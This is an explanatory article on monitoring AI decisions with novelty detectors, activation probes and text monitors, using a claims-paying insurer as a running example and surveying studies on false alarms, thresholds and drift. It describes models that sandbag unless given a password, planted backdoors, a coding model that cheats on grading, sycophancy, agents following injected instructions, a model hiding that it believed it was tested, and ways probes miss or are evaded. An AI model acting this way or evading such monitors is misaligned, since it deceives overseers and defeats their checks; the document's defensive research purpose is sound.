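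The model that underperforms on tests provides the best example of failure on an ordinary-looking input. It answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, so it fails on plain questions with nothing added. A group of prompts about the multiple-choice format scored 12.7. Part of that score may come from the format itself, which was probably rare among the 10,000 harmless prompts.

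Haselhorst and colleagues designed the method for auditing a model before use. The insurer could also run it on each incoming claim, but would have to keep a second model of similar size running and match it again after each update. The insurer would also need a clean model to start from.

### From planted behaviours to natural failures

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know for certain when the model took the unusual route, which they otherwise wouldn't. But planting also tends to make a behaviour easier to detect, because a planted behaviour has a definite trigger, is absent from the trusted data, and is trained into a model that already works. Each of the three methods from 2026 relies on at least one of these properties.

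The claims model reads the invoice total that includes an unpaid balance just as it reads any other total. If we slightly change the parameters involved in reading totals, the loss on this invoice will probably move together with the losses on trusted ones. The layer fingerprint should look normal too, and a clean copy trained on ordinary claims would probably make the same mistake. A detector has no separate mechanism to find, because the wrong answer comes from the model's normal mechanism for reading totals.

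Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss fabricated facts, because it detects activations that have moved in a consistent direction and fabrication may only make them more scattered. They conclude that monitoring factual accuracy would need a different version of the score.

The two publicly released models that may censor political topics are the closest thing to a natural test, since nobody planted that behaviour for the experiment. Their signal was much weaker than the signal for the backdoors, and for DeepSeek it was below one standard deviation. Even this comparison can't show that anyone intended the behaviour, because the score may reflect any effect of the models' later training. Similarly, the coding cheat's developers trained it almost entirely on tasks that involve grading, so a difference on prompts about grading may come from that training and not from a disposition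 to cheat.

Trusted data are also harder to obtain outside the laboratory. Keenan and colleagues note that their method requires examples on which both the model's answers and its processing can be trusted. A settled claim shows at most that the payment was acceptable. In one of their image tests, putting the backdoor trigger into 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. An undiscovered failure could affect a similar or larger share of the insurer's settled claims.

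Jenner worries more generally that any benchmark with known answers may be a poor stand-in for realistic cases. A model with a planted backdoor has practised the backdoor behaviour in training, but many safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well until its first opportunity to do serious harm, and that model might never have practised the harmful behaviour. Johnston and colleagues expect performance to change on real tasks, possibly falling to chance, and recommend testing on benchmarks close to the intended use. Attackers can also evade detectors of this kind in some cases.

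These methods are therefore best suited to a specific risk, such as a claims model from a supplier whose training the insurer can't inspect. For ordinary mistakes, the insurer would have to run its own test. It could pair each payment that handlers later overturned with a correct one for the same treatment, from the same clinic and for a similar amount. If the detector scores the wrong payment higher in most pairs, it is responding to something those features don't explain. If it does so in only half, its alarms are little help in judging whether a routine-looking payment is right.

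## How does a novelty alarm compare with a probe trained on known failures?

Once handlers have overturned a few hundred payments, the insurer can train a probe to recognise such payments directly. The probe reads the same activations as a novelty detector, but it uses labels to learn which differences matter. The detectors tested on quirky models had only trusted examples to learn from.

### From labelled claims to a score

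The insurer runs each labelled claim through the claims model and records the activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers *x*_j for each of the *n* tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest design, a linear probe that multiplies each token's activations by a list of weights *w* and averages the results over the tokens. With a constant *b* added, the score and the estimate *q* that the payment is wrong are

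*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*_j + *b*

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the claims model. It minimises the average loss over the training payments, where the loss is −log *q* for a wrong payment and −log(1 − *q*) for a correct one. The claims model already computes activations for each new claim, so the probe adds only a multiplication and an average.

The insurer can convert *q* into a probability of error, which it can't do with a raw novelty score. Suppose half the training claims were wrong payments, but only 1% of actual approvals are wrong. A *q* of 0.95 then means that the activations are 19 times as likely to occur with a wrong payment as with a correct one. This raises the odds of error from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, a 16% chance. With the review and error costs assumed earlier, escalation is worthwhile above a 5% chance of error, which corresponds to a *q* of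 about 0.84. This works only if the probe's estimates are accurate, and there is no reason to trust them on claims unlike any in the training set.

### One direction or every direction

A model with just two activations shows what the insurer gains and loses. On ordinary correct payments, both activations vary independently around 0 with variance 1. The handlers have found one kind of wrong payment, for treatment dated before the policy began. These payments have the same spread but are centred at (3, 0). The best linear probe is then

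*s* = 3*x*₁ − 4.5

which gives the second activation no weight. The novelty detector instead measures the distance from (0, 0). To flag 5% of ordinary correct payments, the probe's threshold has to be at *x*₁ = 1.64 and the novelty detector's at a distance of 2.45. On a plot, the probe flags everything to the right of a vertical line, and the novelty detector flags everything outside a circle.

Two new groups of claims now arrive with the same spread. Harmless Portuguese invoices are centred at (0, 5), and forged letterheads are centred at (0, −5).

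| Claims | Centre | Flagged by probe | Flagged by novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct payments | (0, 0) | 5% | 5% |
| Treatment before the policy began | (3, 0) | 91% | 77% |
| Portuguese invoices | (0, 5) | 5% | Over 99% |
| Forged letterheads | (0, −5) | 5% | Over 99% |

The probe catches more of the known failures and doesn't waste the handlers' time on Portuguese invoices. But it flags forgeries no more often than correct payments, because its training examples included no forgeries. The novelty detector catches nearly all the forgeries, but it can't separate them from the Portuguese invoices, which are just as far from the centre.

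Irrelevant activations make the novelty detector much less effective, as the example with Bob's questions showed. If we add 998 of them here, each with variance 1, the detector catches only about 8% of the known failures and 14% of the forgeries. A probe that has found the right direction still catches 91%, but it needs labeled examples to find that direction. With 100 wrong and 100 correct payments, a probe that points from the average correct payment to the average wrong one would catch about half.

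Saghir's hate-speech experiment showed the same advantage on real text. Using the same features, a classifier trained on labels did better than chance, while a distance measure did worse than chance.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. A model may answer a high-stakes question correctly, so the probe gives evidence about how serious a mistake would be, not how likely one is. An insurer needs both kinds of evidence to set its escalation threshold.

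Instead of waiting for real cases to accumulate, they had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could identify from giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". The insurer could similarly have a language model write invoices for treatment outside the policy dates. It could then have a probe at launch, before handlers have overturned any decisions, but only for failures that somebody has thought to describe.

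The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. McKenzie and colleagues tested them on six datasets quite unlike the training messages, including chatbot conversations, medical records, discussions of mental health and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which is good evidence that a probe can work on unfamiliar data. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and human annotators largely agreed with its labels on the samples they checked. The researchers discarded the cases GPT-4o found ambiguous, so the test was easier than real use.

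Probes that used every token did best, whether they took a plain average or learned which tokens to weight more heavily (an "attention probe"). A probe that read only the last token did consistently worse, so an insurer that has saved only the last token's activations may have to rerun its old claims through the model.

An alternative to a probe is a second language model that monitors the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with monitors they had trained for the task and others they had only prompted. By AUROC, the probes beat monitors with 1 billion parameters and did about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion. The largest monitors, with 27 and 70 billion, did better than the probes, and the best of them also caught more cases at a strict false-positive rate. But a probe needs only about a millionth of the computation, because it reuses activations that the monitored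 model has already computed.

A natural way to combine a probe with a language model is to run the probe on everything and the language model on a selection. McKenzie and colleagues tested a version in which the language model reads the share *k* of conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the final score for those conversations is the average of the two models' scores. One fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters did as well when it read only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it read all of them. Even a language model that was worse than the probe improved the combined result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

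But the insurer shouldn't copy the selection rule. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, so scores near the median were the least certain. If only 1% of payments are wrong, the median payment is almost certainly fine, and a good probe will put most of the wrong ones in the top few percent, which this rule never sends to the second stage. The insurer should instead send claims that score near or above its escalation threshold.

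Labelled examples from the probe's deployment setting also help. Adding 32 of them to the synthetic training data clearly improved the probe, and with more it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter monitor, which had received only instructions. McKenzie and colleagues didn't train the language models on these examples, so the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from new labels.

### Phrasing and trigger words

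The high-stakes probe also flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. It could also fail to flag a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". These errors suggest that a probe may learn the words that tend to accompany a problem instead of the problem itself.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts generally miss malicious prompts unlike those they were trained on. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations in seven open models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On three unfamiliar datasets, the probes correctly accepted 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but recognised at most 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and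 43% of those in AdvBench. Some probes recognised almost none.

Two further experiments suggest the cause. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detected harm should have accepted these cleaned prompts, but the probes tested still flagged most of them. In the second, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The table shows accuracy on AdvBench for probes trained with harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection.

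| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Rewording fixed most of the errors, so the probes had relied heavily on how a request is phrased, which Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns. The other surface cue was trigger words. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases came close to the probes' accuracy on familiar data, so those tests required little understanding.

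These results seem to conflict with an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but this is partly because the measures differ. Each of the unfamiliar datasets was entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so Wang and colleagues could only report accuracy at a fixed threshold. If a probe scores every malicious prompt at −1 and every harmless one at −2, a threshold of 0 misses every malicious prompt, even though the probe ranks the prompts perfectly.

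A later experiment suggests that something like this happens. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and tested each probe on a dataset they had left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained without HarmBench ranked that dataset's malicious prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had detected 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on their training data. David and Fomin trained on more varied data, which probably explains part of the difference.

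The probe also improved, with little extra computation, when the system added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input. The system reads the probe at the end of that instruction, then discards the instruction before the model answers. This raised the AUROC on HarmBench to 0.91, and the average over datasets by up to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". An instruction only to read carefully gave little or no benefit on average, and on one dataset it lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63. The gain was small on Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already close to perfect.

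If most of the insurer's overturned payments came from one clinic, the probe might learn that clinic's wording. To check, the insurer could correct the treatment dates on those invoices and change nothing else. If the probe still flags them, it is responding to something other than the dates. The insurer should also reset the threshold whenever the mix of claims changes, because the old threshold may flag far too many or too few claims even if the probe still ranks them well.

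### Does the monitor need the original activations?

Text monitors and activation monitors can both learn from labels, so the insurer still has to decide whether using activations is worth the extra effort. Oldfield and colleagues tested one part of this question by examining whether a monitor needs activations from the run that produced the decision or can use those from a similar run.

The first task involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model read online forum posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, and chose one of two answers. It answered each post twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint about the answer the user preferred. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, and only in cases where the model had followed it. It had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.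 In the second task, a model retrieved a proposed software change and decided whether to accept it. Notes attached to the change contained an injected instruction to accept, and the monitor had to predict whether the instruction had changed the model's decision.

The insurer's equivalent would be an invoice on which the vet has written "this treatment is covered in full". The insurer could collect labels without any handlers by running old claims through the model with and without such a line and recording whether the decision changes. It couldn't do the same with live claims, because it wouldn't know in advance which line to remove.

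The monitor was more powerful than a linear probe. It was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added throughout the model, that was turned on only after the conversation ended. It was then given a question, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and was trained to output "yes" or "no" using the stored activations of the whole conversation.

Oldfield and colleagues compared this with monitors trained on activations from three altered copies of each conversation:

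- a paraphrased copy, in which another model had lightly reworded the prompt
- a serialised copy, with the original words packed into a single user message
- a re-prompted copy, with the original conversation word for word after a new system prompt, which explained that it was a replay

Every monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run. Two baselines needed no trained monitor. The first was to ask the model the same question directly, and the second was to use the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible answers. The table shows AUROCs for sycophancy.

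| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gap between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Re-prompted copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

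The original run had the highest average on both tasks for every model tested, but it beat the best altered copy by at most 0.014. Changing the wording lowered the average much more than changing the format did, so the details of the text seem to matter more than using activations from the exact moment of decision.

The gains were often larger on less stable cases, in which paraphrasing the prompt without a hint had changed the model's answer. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one with the original activations remained the best for every model. The gap between the two answers became far less reliable, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the stable cases. Claims on which a slight rewording could change the decision are good candidates for escalation, so the original activations may be more useful to the insurer than the small average gain suggests.

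The original activations also helped before the model had seen any hint. On Qwen3-14B, a monitor that read only the neutral run and then the hint's text could predict whether the hint would change the answer, and did so better with the original activations than with the altered copies.

Oldfield and colleagues' result helps decide where to run a monitor. If an insurer can't read activations while its model is working on live claims, it can rerun the saved text through a copy of the model overnight and lose little accuracy on average. But the experiments used single-word answers with no written reasoning, so the loss might be larger for long tasks. The result also doesn't show that text alone is nearly as good as activations, because every altered copy went through the same model and every monitor still had that model's activations. Gao's experiments, described earlier, come closer to testing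 that, and the benefit of adding activations there ranged from large to none depending on the task.

### Rules built from smaller concepts

A probe trained on a broad category such as hate speech may also flag harmless conversations about ethnic cultures, because the two share much of the same subject matter. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by detecting smaller concepts, which they call "cognitive elements", and combining them with logical rules. Their 23 elements include making a threat, discussing taxation, creating content and directing someone to click on a link.

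For each element, they collected a few hundred short texts, such as threatening sentences. They then had the monitored model revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded the activations as it wrote. A small network learned to recognise all the elements from these activations. In use, it scores the conversation in short segments and keeps a list of the elements that have appeared, which the system compares with its rules. The rule for tax scams, for instance, is

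threat AND taxation

Neither element triggers the rule alone, so the model can discuss tax returns freely. When an alarm occurs, a reviewer can see which elements caused it and where. The insurer might write a rule that triggers when "approving a payment" and "treatment outside the policy dates" occur together. It could add or change rules without retraining the detector, as long as the detector had already been trained to detect their elements.

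Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, using conversations generated by a language model. For each kind, they included 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. Ordinary classifiers, each trained on activations for one kind of misuse, had an average false-positive rate of 7%, compared with less than 0.5% for the rules. For phishing, the rates were 35% and 0%. The rules improved the ranking far less than they improved precision, raising the average AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.99.

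The advantage was less reliable outside these tests. The false-positive rate was 0.8% on one collection of everyday dialogues but 8.8% on UltraChat, which contains general conversations with an assistant. A rule can also detect only combinations that somebody has written down, so it is no better than a probe at catching the forged letterhead unless someone has thought of forgery and supplied examples of it.

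The experiments offer some support for using activations instead of text. GPT-4, with instructions describing what to look for, matched the rules on plain conversations. When Rozenfeld and colleagues hid the misuse in harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions, while the rules caught more than 85% in every category. In another test, a model promoted a product in its medical advice, and the rules caught 73% of cases while GPT-4 caught 24%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a stronger model might close much of this gap.

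### What the laboratories run

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind these probes, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, and the hardest change to handle was a longer prompt. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. At that length, the pooling problem described earlier for invoices is far worse. Averaging the probe's scores across the prompt hides a short harmful request, while using the highest score causes more false alarms.

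They chose a probe as a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The table compares it with some alternatives. The last column combines nine kinds of error and counts false alarms on everyday requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
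| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the selected design but made training 22 times more expensive. The selected probe performed nearly as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, it missed 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise an attack, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

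Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system with two thresholds. It accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Two thresholds suit the insurer better than a band around the median because the insurer can place them wherever its own errors occur.

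OpenAI also puts probes first when it monitors its own use of its models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Probes do best when the developer can describe the kinds of harm in advance and write or collect examples of them, as both companies can. An insurer worried about mistakes in treatment dates can do the same, but it can't collect examples of mistakes nobody has imagined.

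Anthropic is working on a less restrictive kind of activation monitor. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) explains that models increasingly work things out without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

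*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make such a translation. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so it needs no labelled failures. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a description could help a claims handler more than a novelty score alone, because it might indicate what is unusual about the claim. But training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true, so the handler would still have to check them against the invoice.

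## What do false alarms cost in production?

A handler spends time on every alarm, real or false, so the workload a monitor creates depends mostly on how many harmless decisions it flags. The pet insurer's 10,000 payments a month were a fairly easy case because one in a hundred was wrong. Many systems make far more decisions and far fewer serious mistakes.

### A million decisions a day

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, 100 of them are wrong, and each review takes five minutes. The table compares a loose threshold with a strict one, using the earlier costs of €10 for a review and €200 for a wrong decision.

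| | 1% false positives, 90% recall | 0.1% false positives, 70% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless decisions flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Review time per day | 841 hours | 89 hours |
| Cost of reviews | €100,890 | €10,700 |
| Losses avoided | €18,000 | €14,000 |

The loose threshold would keep 105 people busy for eight hours a day and cost more than five times what it saves. The strict threshold misses 20 more bad decisions but saves at least as much as it costs.

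With these costs, escalation is worthwhile only if more than 5% of alarms are real. If π is the share of decisions that are bad, this means

false-positive rate < 19 · recall · π/(1 − π)

At 90% recall, the limit is about 17% for the insurer, where π is 1%, but only 0.17% here, where π is 0.01%. The same detector could therefore save the insurer money but be useless here. The operator can also calculate a limit from its staffing. Ten reviewers can handle 960 alarms a day, so the false-positive rate has to stay just below 0.1%.

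AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in production. It doesn't depend on how rare bad decisions are, and it averages over thresholds that would raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose detector A ranks 90% of bad decisions above every harmless one and the other 10% below every harmless one. Detector B ranks every bad decision above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches 90% of the bad decisions and B catches none. To catch any, B would have to flag about 100,000 harmless decisions a day.

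### What one alarm interrupts

A false-positive rate also means little until we know the alarm unit, the thing on which one alarm costs one review. Suppose an AI agent takes ten steps to settle a claim, a monitor scores every step, and any alarm sends the whole claim to a handler. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and the false alarms are independent, the share of harmless claims it sends for review is

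1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A monitor that flags 5% of harmless steps would flag 64% of harmless 20-step claims if false alarms were independent. They rarely are, since whatever makes one step look odd often affects the next. For ten-step claims, the share flagged could be anywhere from 5%, if false alarms always occurred together, to 50%, if they never did. The insurer can't work out the rate per claim from the rate per step alone, so it has to measure it directly. To keep the rate per claim at 5% with ten independent steps, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of harmless steps.

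### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

A threshold that flags 1% of a small sample may flag 3% of the next month's claims. To have some assurance, suppose the insurer takes *m* harmless claims and sets the threshold at their highest score. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all harmless claims score above it. For that to happen, all *m* claims must have missed the top-scoring share α, and the probability of this is at most (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping it below 5% requires

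*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The minimum number of harmless claims needed is roughly 3/α, where α is the limit on the false-alarm rate. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee good recall. With only 59 claims, a single strange but harmless invoice can push the threshold so high that the monitor catches almost nothing. More claims allow a lower threshold. With 372 harmless claims, the same reasoning lets an operator set the threshold at the 12th-highest score for a 5% limit.

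The units also have to come from the same distribution as future cases and be independent, so ten runs of one task count as one unit. The insurer has thousands of settled claims and can certify a rate of 0.1% fairly easily, but a company that has just launched an agent may not have 2,995 separate harmless tasks.

### Four monitors at their locked thresholds

Gao used this method to test whether monitors with good AUROCs also work at thresholds that keep false alarms acceptably low. The audit covers four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model will refuse a request, predicting whether an agent will follow instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output (using the AgentDojo benchmark), and predicting whether a browser agent will fail at a task in customer-management software.

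For each task, Gao compared a text-based monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases and kept them fixed for the test. The table shows the results for the combination.

| Task | AUROC | Harmless units for setting thresholds | 5% limit: false positives | 5% limit: recall | 10% limit: false positives | 10% limit: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
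| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | 0.799 | 100 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Failed browser tasks | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped on the first two tasks. Their large gains over text at the 5% limit, described earlier, shrank at the 10% limit, where using activations instead of text raised recall from 67% to 74% for high-stakes requests and from 74% to 78% for refusals. The gain for high-stakes requests could be due to chance. Gao had required 80% recall at both limits, and neither monitor reached it. For high-stakes requests, part of the reason is that there were only 69 harmless units, so the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest score. That threshold allowed far fewer false alarms than the limit did and probably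 lowered recall.

About a fifth of the refusal requests in the test set also appeared in the training data. Among the other 762, adding activations still raised recall from 62% to 71% at the 5% limit, so the overlap doesn't explain the gain.

The AgentDojo results were much worse. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten runs as one alarm unit, because a real system might retry a task. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe run sets off the monitor, and as caught if any unsafe run does. One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs. At the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run, and at the 10% limit it caught four. Grouping the runs makes the test harder, because the threshold has to be high enough that in most cases every safe run stays below it.

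The other monitors erred in the opposite direction, exceeding the 10% limit. The main probe, which read only the last token, raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The text monitor and the combination each raised them on 15, or 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, a result as bad as the main probe's would occur about 0.2% of the time. The two sets of cases therefore almost certainly differed in some way, and the difference affected the text monitor as much as the others.

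False alarms can also be concentrated in one group. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised only two false alarms, both on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace (an office chat service). Its false-positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. An insurer could similarly meet its overall limit while delaying most payments to Portuguese-speaking customers, so it should measure the rate for each group separately.

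For the browser agent, 23 harmless units were too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. In that case Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm, so its false-positive rate and its recall are both zero.

Gao also showed that improving AUROC can be the wrong goal. Training the refusal monitor to rank well only at low false-positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This doesn't show that the method is reliable, since Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

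The audit is small. AgentDojo supplied 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than Gao's set minimum, and the test covered one attack on one 7-billion-parameter model. The results also depend heavily on the ten-run unit. With one run per case, the text monitor's recall at the 5% limit was 36% instead of 5%. Gao didn't measure the cost of reviews. The monitors were trained with labels, so their recall figures don't carry over to novelty detectors, but the problems with setting thresholds do, because a novelty score needs a threshold too.

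### When the customers change

An input detector raises more false alarms when the insurer's customers or their documents change. Suppose the detector flags 1% of correct payments, and then a chain of clinics that sends in 4% of claims adopts a new template. If the detector flags every invoice in the new template, its false-positive rate rises to about 5%, even though the claims model may still read those invoices correctly. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, mild noise caused the input detector to flag every image.

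A harmless input can also resemble a dangerous one. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading prompts as text, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The probe they selected, which reads activations, flagged fewer of the security questions (6.7%) but more of the ordinary prompts (0.7%). When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. This weighting reduces false alarms for most users but allows more for people who work in security. OpenAI warns such users that its safeguards may affect legitimate work while it calibrates its classifiers.

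A novelty detector would treat small groups of customers in much the same way, although neither of these monitors measures novelty. If 1% of invoices are in Portuguese, a detector with an overall false-positive rate of 2% could flag every one of them.

### When the model changes

An activation detector can start raising false alarms even when the claims haven't changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probes or thresholds.

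In eight of nine tests on early updates, mostly from a base model to one trained to follow instructions, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case, an update of Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In nine tests on later updates, such as from one instruction-following version to the next, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Later updates may affect the rate less, but the two groups also differed in how the model received its prompts, so this comparison can't establish that.

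The case where the rate fell is more dangerous, because nobody complains about missing alarms. After another Mistral update, the probe's recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, by 1.3, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But a harmless prompt now sets off the alarm if it scores only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of them do. Real updates also change how widely the scores are spread. Using both the mean and the spread, Shire and Kim reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the later tests.

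Changes to the prompt may have a similar effect. Shire and Kim also tested the probe on 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. When an update of Llama-3 added a standard block of text before the user's message, the probe flagged these prompts 5.2 times as often. When an update of OLMo-2 replaced raw text with a chat format, the probe flagged them 10.4 times as often. The updates also changed the models' weights, so the new format may not explain the whole increase. But in four later updates that kept the format, flags rose by at most 14%. If the insurer rewrites the claims model's instructions, it should therefore check the probe's threshold again, even though the scores of an input detector that reads only the invoice would not change.

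Some probes also raise more false alarms on very long inputs. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested adds up the highest token score from each of 20 scoring functions. It flagged 1.1% of harmless short prompts but 82% of harmless very long ones. The alarm-unit problem therefore arises with tokens as well as with steps.

### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold after a model update takes little work and no new labels. When Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold on their scores, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine early tests. The insurer can also decide whether a reset is necessary by counting how many stored claims score above the old threshold. On the early updates, across many layers, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least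 doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC.

Realigning the new activations with the old ones worked well for Duan, who judged it by AUROC, but it is not enough by itself to keep the false-positive rate on target. Shire and Kim found that realignment preserved AUROC but left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their cases with one fitting method, and in 13 of 27 with another.

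A new threshold does not fully restore a probe's performance after an update. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, Duan found a median loss in recall of 10 percentage points for probes that detect harmful requests and 12 for those that detect high-stakes requests. The insurer may therefore return to its old number of false alarms but catch fewer mistakes.

The stored cases also have to be harmless. Shire and Kim put ten harmful prompts among the 1,000 and reset the threshold, and the probes then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 cases sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten very high scores are enough to push it above the score of every harmless prompt. Shire and Kim picked the harmful prompts with the highest scores, so undiscovered mistakes among the insurer's settled claims would do less damage. Still, it would make sense for a handler to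 recheck the few highest-scoring claims in the reference set before anyone resets the threshold.

These experiments all used probes. A novelty detector would probably drift more, for the reasons given earlier, but the insurer can refit the detector and then reset its threshold in the same way.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published some figures for classifiers that block harmful requests. These classifiers detect known kinds of harm rather than novelty, but the figures show what false-alarm rates companies consider acceptable. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

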